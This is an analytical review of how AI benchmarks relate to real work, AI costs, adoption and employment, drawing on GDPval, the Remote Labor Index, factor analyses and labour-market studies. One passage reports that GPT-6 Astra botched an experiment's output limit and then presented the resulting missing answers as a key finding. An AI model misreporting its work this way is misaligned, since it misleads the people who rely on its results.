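The second half of the study uses nine occupations, chosen because they appear often in the log and had enough suitable software tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote nearly 5,000 workplace scenarios, each combining three O*NET tasks with tools that might help. The same model then acted as the agent and simulated the tools' responses. In about 3,200 scenarios, the request left out essential details, and the model also played a user whom the agent could ask for them.

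The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow, but it made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. For example, an agent could look up a customer, create an invoice and send it, all in the right order, but enter the wrong amount. Help from the simulated user improved workflow completion but made unsupported claims and tool-call errors more common.

The study plots adoption next to capability for each occupation and concludes that capability is ahead. The comparison is less reliable than it looks in the plot. "Capability" means a perfect workflow score, which a run can get despite errors in the details. "Adoption" means the share of scenarios whose tasks appear at least four times in the log, so a task that appears four times counts as much as one that appears 4,000 times. Many of the chats also involve much older models.

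The index has the data for a frequency-weighted score, but it never multiplies a task's frequency by the agent's success on it. Doing so would be a simple improvement. But one model writes the scenarios, does the work and simulates the tools, so I would want people to check the results before I relied on them at all.

### Self-contained tasks

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI in February 2026. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise, but they think even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can take over a whole digital job.

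Their main reason is that the tasks are self-contained. In each test, the agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in a result. It can't show a client a draft, find out that the client wanted something else, and start again. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide only the files that the task requires. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, which are closer to what an office computer contains, but none of the three includes the wider business, with its policies and plans.

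OpenAI's own data support this concern. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Brand and Burnham expect high scores to bring a change programmers have already seen, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. This seems right as a description of what the tests measure, but it is less secure as a forecast about jobs, because a firm can reorganise its work to suit the AI. If one employee writes clear briefs for tasks that used to occupy five people, the tasks become self-contained and the firm may need fewer people.

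The criticism also applies less to freelancing, where projects tend to come with a brief and little other context. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out freelance work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. An agent could complete every project in the index and still do these other kinds of freelance work poorly.

### What a successful task costs

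Two models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in what it costs to use them. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) proposes that businesses measure

cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of tasks that meet the required standard

The full cost includes computing, employees' time, review, retries and rework. OpenAI suggests starting with one workflow, defining what "done" means, and recording whether each result is ready to use, needs correction or needs a person to finish it.

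Cost matters because models with the same score can cost very different amounts to run, as results from Agents' Last Exam show. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 23 of the 67 tasks in the easiest tier (34.3%), and Composer 2.5, a model from the coding company Cursor, passed the same number. The computing cost $953 for Fable 5 and $23 for Composer 2.5, or about $41 and $1 per success.

Cost per success depends on the mix of tasks, just as an average score does. Fable 5 passed none of the 38 hardest tasks, at a cost of $840. Adding them to the easiest tier raises its cost per success from $41 to $78, though its performance on the easiest tasks is unchanged. Cost per success therefore needs weights that match the user's own workload.

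They also leave out checking, which can cost far more than computing. GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, which costs about $86 at typical wages. If checking the easiest tasks in Agents' Last Exam cost as much, it would add about $250 per success for both models, far more than the $40 difference in their computing costs.

Patwardhan and colleagues include checking in their estimate of how much time AI saves. They assume that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

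expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

A task in the public set takes an average of 404 minutes by hand. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. Adding 109 minutes for review and the time to redo the task by hand in the other 61% of cases gives an expected time of 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times as fast as a person, but using it this way makes the work only 1.12 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%, and even one that always won would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because someone still has to review the output.

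The formula understates the AI's usefulness by treating every loss as work that someone has to redo from scratch, but it also overstates it by leaving out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Mazeika and colleagues propose measuring autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. For each project, they use the freelancer's cost or that of the cheapest AI that succeeds, whichever is lower. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which is large when most attempts fail. The projects cost about $600 each on average, so with a success rate of 15.8%, a client who tried Fable 5 first would save about $95 per project in freelancer fees. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If each attempt used all of it, the client would lose money even before counting the cost of checking the results.

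OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, argues in its scorecard that an expensive model can be the cheapest choice even for routine requests if it gets them right the first time. The argument is sound when checking and rework are expensive. But the supporting comparisons favour OpenAI's own models and count only computing costs, omitting the cost of human review that the scorecard's definition requires. Businesses would do better to calculate the number from their own records.

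### What a frequency-weighted test would need

A frequency-weighted test has to start with a sample of work as it happens. One method would be to contact randomly chosen workers at random moments and turn whatever they are doing into a test item. A task that takes up twice as much of people's time would enter the sample twice as often, so a plain average of the results would estimate the success rate weighted by working time. Drawing items at random from a list of completed tasks would instead weight the success rate by how often each task occurs.

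The designers would then have to keep all the tasks they sampled, including those that take five minutes and those that every model can do. Work they couldn't turn into a test item, such as a difficult phone call, should keep its weight and appear in the results as untested.

None of the tests in this section works like this:

- GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks and screens for ones that look too short.
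- APEX-Agents gives each of its three professions a third of the weight. Its designers did survey 227 professionals about their time and used the answers to guide task writing. But the core activities they drew on took up only 47% of working time, with the rest going to things like meetings, messages and administration.
- Agents' Last Exam aims to cover 55 fields. Version 1.1 has 19 tasks in business and finance and two in law, and these numbers don't come from how much of each kind of work people do.
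- The Open Source Economic Index uses its usage counts to help choose occupations, but not to weight the agent's results.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest in some ways to a representative sample of paid work. Its projects are mostly real transactions, and their average length matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But its designers advertised for work category by category and kept only what evaluators could easily inspect. As a result, it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out common work such as back-end programming.

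The Remote Labor Index also publishes a score weighted by price. At launch, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 against $858. The agents completed so few projects that this order could easily change, but the results show that the number of projects completed is a poor measure of their value.

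Grading is a practical obstacle to building a better test. GDPval's method requires nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. A sample with more short tasks would be cheaper to grade, and an automated judge would be cheaper still. But when the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, which is enough for choosing between them, but estimating how much work AI can do requires an accurate success rate.

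## Whether hard tests predict performance on ordinary tasks

Experts take a long time to grade a sample of real work, while a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds. If scores on tests that are hard for humans predicted how well AI systems do ordinary work, evaluation designers could skip most of the expert grading.

### How quickly models solved the hard tests

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, is a set of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions from many academic fields.

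| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) |

The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports the 5% in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The 97.6%, from the newsletter Latent Space, is the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of the tier. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the exam, reports the 8%. The 74.2% is Fable 5.2's score with tools, which Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

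That 74.2% may be closer to the highest possible score than it looks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or made no physical sense. If the same share of answers were wrong across the whole exam, a perfect expert would score about 84%. The review covered only text questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate in other subjects could be quite different.

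Major mathematical results followed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a proof-checking language. An OpenAI system also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026).

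The rising scores on hard mathematics tests were therefore an early sign of research ability. The useful warning came while scores were still climbing. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped solve long-open problems before it nearly completed Tier 4. But the scores were a poor guide to the size of the results. As late as August 2026, Epoch AI summed up mathematicians' view of AI insights as the sort of thing people regularly come up with.

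A model's scores on mathematics problems make it much easier to predict its performance in mathematical research than in office work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had reported that the best agent's success rate on freelance projects was 15.8%. But such contrasts show little by themselves, because each test's designers chose its difficulty. It is better to compare many models and see whether those that do well on hard tests also do well on work tasks.

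### Do work benchmarks measure a separate ability?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made this comparison using the firm Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. After dropping models with too few scores, Zhu had 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so a model can appear several times.

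Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (multi-step banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using tools while talking to a simulated customer). The other eight include Humanity's Last Exam and tests of graduate-level science, research physics and instruction following. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

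Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as they did with each other.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden scores, called factors, that could explain why some test scores rise and fall together. Suppose pupils who do well in French also do well in German, and those who do well in physics also do well in chemistry, but language marks are unrelated to science marks. Two factors would explain these marks, while one would be enough if marks in all four subjects rose and fell together. A subject's loading on a factor measures how closely its marks follow that factor when the other factors stay the same.

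Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it accounted for more of the variation than the corresponding factor would in random data of the same size. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only the first factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability. The result was the same after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

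Zhu also forced the analysis to produce three factors, to see how the benchmarks would divide. In that version, adjusted for release date, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor:

| Benchmark | Work-like factor | Hard-reasoning factor | Academic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 1.01 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| GDPval | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
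| τ²-Bench | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.31 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

CritPt, one of the hardest tests for people, barely loads on the factor that GDPval loads on. This suggests that hard physics and paid work could draw on different abilities. But the factors are strongly correlated (0.67 between the work-like and hard-reasoning ones), so a model that is good at one is usually good at the other. The loadings are also imprecise, and GDPval's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99.

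"Economic" isn't quite the right name for the work-like factor either. A set of hard command-line problems that Zhu classed as scientific coding loads on it at 0.82, and a general-knowledge test that penalises false answers loads at 0.69. The factor may reflect acting over many steps and avoiding mistakes more than whether anyone pays for the task.

The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors with 29 models and another that found eight with 60. A strict rule applied to 96 configurations can easily miss a real but weak second factor, so the structural result is stronger evidence that one factor dominates than that it is the only one.

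### Predicting a missing score

Zhu's other test, leave-one-out prediction, estimates one benchmark's scores from the others. To predict GDPval, for example, Zhu used a statistical method to learn the relationship between GDPval and the other 11 benchmarks from four-fifths of the configurations, then predicted GDPval scores for the remaining fifth. Repeating this for each fifth gave every configuration a prediction from data that didn't include it.

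The test compares the average of the other 11 scores with three factors calculated from the same scores. If benchmarks measured only one ability, the average should predict about as well as the factors.

| Predictor | Variation explained in the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. They measurably improved predictions for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but the improvement for τ²-Bench could have been due to chance.

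That result holds for linear methods, which multiply each predictor by a weight and add them up. Zhu also tried two tree methods, which sort models into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a score is above 50%. With these, the three factors predicted less accurately than the average did on all four economic benchmarks, and the error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives the linear result more weight because tree methods usually need more than 96 examples and were less accurate than the linear ones here. This is reasonable, but Zhu's plan didn't specify a method, and the increases in error with tree methods are much larger than the improvement with linear ones.

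With linear methods, using three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The leaderboard therefore seems to contain more than one dimension, but the division isn't between tests of work and all other tests.

The design has a serious gap for someone deciding whether hard tests can replace tests of work. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, so the 77% doesn't measure how well academic tests alone predict work. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test, but did not run it.

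Explaining 77% of the variation is also less useful for choosing between leading models than it sounds. The predictions from the average had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve, a predicted gap of one standard deviation gives the right order about 93% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 only about 62%. Using three factors raises the latter to 63%. A general score can thus distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it is little better than chance for two models that score almost the same. Some errors were much larger. Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its other results predicted.

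### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has also tested models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

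Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, though GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher on the index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes.

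For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. If an employee did the same, a manager would probably send back the whole report, even if most of the code and charts were fine.

The models' order on the index was even less informative in the November round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

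This is direct evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can perform very differently at work, but it comes from two models and one employer. With only 11 tasks, as in October, a 50-point difference on a single task changes the average by about 4.5 points, so strong results on a few tasks could account for much of the 17-point gap. Epoch's work is also mostly research and communication, so a firm that processes insurance claims might get a different result.

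The employee standard is deliberately demanding, and the choice of tasks makes the result look worse for AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The score therefore can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch's work AI could take over. That estimate would need to include chart-making, weighted by how often staff do it.

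Another work benchmark puts the same two models in the opposite order, so basing a test on work doesn't make it a reliable guide to other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their 206 tasks but found it weak at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar pattern on academic and programming tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that it scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch's index but 164 on a software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

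Kan and colleagues also reject choosing domains by share of GDP or from O*NET. They argue that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields, and that many common tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. Some users' experience fits this argument. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but expects it to be no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

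If that is right, progress on hard tasks can continue for years with little visible effect on common ones. This supports using hard tasks to compare the most expensive models, but not using those scores to estimate what AI can do for a letting agent or a town clerk, whose work the benchmark excludes.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly and colleagues at Google instead built a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

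The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell far more, and the worst had a gap of 80 percentage points between the share of questions it answered correctly at least once and the share it answered correctly consistently.

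Much of the leading models' drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If each answer is independently right 97% of the time, all four will be right about 89% of the time. Small error rates add up in the same way over the steps of a long job. The consistency score is still the better guide for someone who wants to automate a task, because a system that reads invoices, for example, has to keep reading them correctly when they vary slightly.

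The 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable AI is in everyday use, because the benchmark gives extra weight to surprising failures, just as Humanity's Last Exam gives extra weight to expert knowledge. The team began with examples of AI failures that had spread on social media. They then kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd to a person. This excluded questions that all five models always answered correctly, even ones people ask constantly.

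Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. This matters more to a company that uses AI to inspect photographs of damaged cars than to one that uses it to draft letters.

Two weeks before the benchmark was published, Mollick (2026) argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI's uneven performance is no longer mainly a matter of simple errors. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 as good as human experts at many computer tasks but still well behind people on important parts of others. The two views are compatible if simple errors have become rare in text but remain common enough in images for a determined team to collect them.

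Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score. The same model came 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's staff work, so dependability on easy questions predicted success on longer, open-ended tasks no better than the general index did.

### One general ability or many uneven ones

Epoch AI takes seriously two possible explanations for the strong correlations between benchmarks. Models may have a general ability, comparable to IQ in people, that helps with almost everything. Alternatively, AI companies may collect training data separately for mathematics, coding, office work and other fields, and improve their models in all of these fields with each release.

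If a general ability is responsible, a model that scores higher in mathematics should also do somewhat better on a task that no company has trained for, whereas if separate training is responsible, it may do no better.

Shared progress over time can produce a high correlation even when two abilities compete. Consider four invented models:

| Released | Mathematics | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30% | 40% |
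| 2025 | 40% | 30% |
| 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and office work scores is 0.92. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at office work, so choosing between the two 2026 models by their mathematics scores would lead an office to pick the worse one for its work.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so the shared trend over time may explain a large part of the factor or none of it. But the average of the other benchmarks predicted economic scores much better than date and scale alone, 77% against 46%, so newer models being better at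 everything doesn't fully explain the correlation.

More leaderboard entries would help less than they would if the models were independent. The 96 complete configurations come from 89 distinct models, many of them from the same few companies, which reuse data and training methods from one model to the next. Zhu repeated the predictive test with one entry per model and got nearly the same gain. But that test still treats two models from one company as independent, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

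Some evidence suggests that models' abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on, and that they write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch is less sure that ability carries over to tasks whose results are hard to check. Much ordinary work is hard to check, including work that requires the judgement models lacked in Epoch's own tests.

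Uneven training could also explain why open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's October round. Epoch suggests that developers with less money may concentrate on a few central fields, such as coding, and neglect many others. If so, the same score on a hard test would be weaker evidence of how well their models do ordinary tasks than it would be for models trained more broadly.

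Higher scores on a hard test are reasonable evidence that one generation of models will do ordinary work better than the last, as long as companies keep training for both. They are weak evidence about which of two models released in the same month will do that work better, and no evidence about how often either will get it right. A better study would predict scores on every work benchmark from academic tests alone, and compare only models released within a few months of each other. Few companies release leading models in so short a period, so the study would need results from several periods to tell whether the scores rise together because of a general ability or because companies improve both kinds of performance at the same time.

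## Which measures predict AI adoption and changes in employment

A set of weights that identifies the work AI will change should predict the occupations in which people adopt AI and employment later changes. Economists have begun to check exposure ratings and usage logs against both outcomes.

### Who adopts AI

In the US survey by Bick and colleagues, the best exposure scores explained about half of the variation in adoption between occupations. Exposure seems to explain even more of the variation between countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), exposure alone explains 77% of the variation in Claude use, 81% in OpenAI's usage statistics and 61% in Microsoft's measure of adoption. But countries with many exposed office jobs also tend to have higher incomes and better internet access, which may account for some of the variation attributed to exposure.

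Exposure did much worse in a representative survey of German employees. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, found that it explained only 14% of the variation in adoption between occupations. Their explanation is that ratings measure whether AI can help with a task but not whether using it pays. In their model, adoption depends on comparative advantage. Put simply, AI gets the task if

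AI's productivity ÷ cost of using AI > worker's productivity ÷ wage

Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and writes ten reports, so each report costs $20. An AI system could produce 30 usable reports a day, but running it and checking its work would cost $900 a day, or $30 per report. The firm would save money by keeping the worker, even though the AI produces three times as many reports. If the same worker earned $400 a day, each report would cost $40 and the firm would save money by switching to the AI, but the exposure rating would be the same.

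An index built on this idea explains almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations, and it differs substantially from the exposure-only model for about 30% of workers. However, the comparison favors the new index because Lindenlaub and colleagues infer the cost of using AI for each task from observed adoption, so they partly fit the index to the outcome it explains. Predicting adoption in another country or a later year would be a harder test. The basic argument is still persuasive, and it implies that a benchmark meant to forecast adoption should report the cost of a successful task as well as the success rate.

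Measuring how much AI has recently improved at a task may also help predict adoption. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* scores occupations' exposure to AI at successive stages of its development. The increase in exposure since the stage before generative AI predicts reported adoption better than the level of exposure does, and exposure to AI at that earlier stage doesn't explain who uses generative AI now. An occupation that older software could already help with may have little new to gain from a chatbot.

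### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory tried to narrow exposure down to the uses most likely to affect jobs. In simplified form, their score for an occupation is

observed exposure = Σ time share(t) × a(t)

where a(t) is 0 if the 2023 ratings give task t a β of 0, or if Claude's logs contain too little work-related use of it. Otherwise a(t) is 1 for fully automated use and 0.5 for use that assists a worker. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on data entry, which companies automate with Claude, and 20% on letters, which people write with Claude's help. If no other task qualifies, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

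The usage requirement greatly lowers the scores. For example, authorising drug refills has a β of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it, so it adds nothing to the score. According to the ratings, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but their observed exposure is 33%. Programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, score zero.

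Massenkoff and McCrory compared these scores with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each ten-point increase in observed exposure. At that rate, the difference in projected growth between programmers and cooks would be about 4.5 points over the decade, or less than half a point a year. They found no such relationship for β alone. Since the new score adds time shares, work use and automation to β, the comparison doesn't show which of these additions accounts for the relationship.

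A score that matches employment projections may also fail to predict actual changes in employment. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that official forecasts have added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends. A projected decline may continue a trend that began with ordinary software, as it probably does for bookkeepers, so a score can match the projection even if AI has no effect. An earlier attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of them had grown at a healthy rate.

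The evidence on employment is weaker. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap between the groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the unexposed group's. That is enough to detect a white-collar recession that raised the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but the method could miss a slow decline in employment.

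They did find a possible effect on workers aged 22 to 25. Since ChatGPT's release, these workers have started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at an average rate 14% lower than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and older workers show no such fall. A young person who isn't hired into one of these occupations may keep their current job, take a different one or return to school, none of which would raise the unemployment rate.

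The exact formula seems to have little effect on how occupations rank. Massenkoff and McCrory varied choices such as how much use counts as significant and how much extra weight to give automation, and the ranking stayed very similar. But all these versions used one company's logs.

### The same formula with other companies' logs

Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the logs matters. They matched ten log-based scores to 13.1 million US survey records from 2015 to 2024. They then used the same method with each score to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones.

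Two of the ten scores adjust for who uses the platform. With the other eight, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. The smallest estimate uses Claude.ai conversations from December 2024, and the largest uses Claude.ai conversations from February 2026. But when Yin and Ogut applied a version of Massenkoff and McCrory's formula to each data release, the estimate shrank over the same period, from 0.11 to 0.08 points. Newer data can therefore make the apparent effect larger or smaller, depending on how a researcher turns conversations into scores.

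Yin and Ogut also found that, in each of three Anthropic data releases, higher exposure was associated with lower employment when the formula used consumer data from Claude.ai, and with higher employment when it used enterprise data from the API. However, none of the positive API estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used the raw shares of conversations without the formula, both sources gave negative estimates.

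Platform selection is their explanation for the instability. In simplified form, their model is

measured exposure = (share of conversations ÷ share of employment) × true exposure

Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, but 32% of Claude.ai conversations and 52% of API conversations. Food preparation and serving makes up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of Claude.ai conversations. The ratio in the formula is therefore about 9.5 for computing and 0.08 for food preparation. Even if AI could help equally with both kinds of work, computing would score about 120 times as high. Collecting more conversations from the same users would make the score more precise without removing the bias.

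Yin and Ogut remove it by dividing each occupation's score by its ratio. The estimated effect of observed exposure on employment then falls by 93%, from 0.14 points to a statistically insignificant 0.01. The estimated effect for the score based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, falls by 42% and remains significant.

This correction may be too strong for observed exposure. Dividing by the ratio is correct only if scores rise in proportion to the number of users, but the formula counts a task when its use passes a threshold, so doubling the number of programmers on Claude wouldn't double programmers' scores. The correction lowers programmers' exposure from 75% to 8% when it uses the ratio for the whole computing group, and it raises a kitchen job's exposure from 5% to 63%. An occupation with no recorded use stays at zero, however exposed its tasks are. Yin and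 Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range, which is safer than choosing either. But the range is valid only if selection of tasks within occupations biases the result in the same direction as selection between occupations.

They also repeated the comparison with official job projections using other measures of exposure and use. For each measure, the table shows the difference in projected growth over the decade for an increase of one standard deviation.

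| Measure | Difference in projected growth (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.70 | Yes |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.38 | Yes |
| Copilot score | −1.50 | Yes |
| Claude.ai conversations, December 2024 | +0.43 | No |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | −0.68 | Yes |
| Claude API conversations, February 2026 | +0.34 | No |
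| ChatGPT use | +1.74 | Yes |
| AI use reported by US workers | +1.67 | Yes |

The ChatGPT result deserves little weight because the published data divide occupations into only a few broad groups, and every job in a group gets the same value. The survey result deserves more weight because it comes from workers' own reports, so platform selection can't explain it. It implies that forecasters expect faster growth where workers use AI more.

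One reason may be that surveys of workers include AI users but leave out people who have lost their jobs. If a company replaces half of its support staff with a chatbot and the remaining staff don't use AI themselves, reported use in that occupation is zero. A high adoption rate among workers is therefore a poor predictor of job losses. Yin and Ogut make a similar point about logs, which contain more evidence of AI helping current users than of AI replacing workers.

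None of the study's employment estimates reliably measures AI's effect. For six of the ten scores, employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022. The study is better evidence that researchers can get different results depending on which logs they use.

### Young workers and automated tasks

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, study employment using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by β.

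They find no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

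The gap comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This fits with Massenkoff and McCrory's results, since a firm that stops recruiting juniors can shrink an occupation without making anyone unemployed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Claude's logs to separate uses that substitute for human work from uses that complement it. They entered three measures into one regression, and the table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

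| Measure from Claude's logs | March 2025 data | Later data, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | −9.8% | −8.4% |
| Complementary use | +1.6% | −1.0% |
| Overall use | −2.9% | −2.3% |

Only the automation results are statistically significant. Among workers aged 41 to 49, complementary use is associated with a 2.4% increase in employment. How people use AI for a task therefore predicts what happens to young workers better than how often they use it. A benchmark weighted only by the number of requests would give the same weight to a task that companies have automated and an equally common task on which people ask for advice.

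Platform selection probably affects the automation measure less than it affects a count of conversations, because the measure is a proportion of each occupation's conversations. Selection still has some effect, because occupations with too little use to measure count as zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they dropped occupations with little use.

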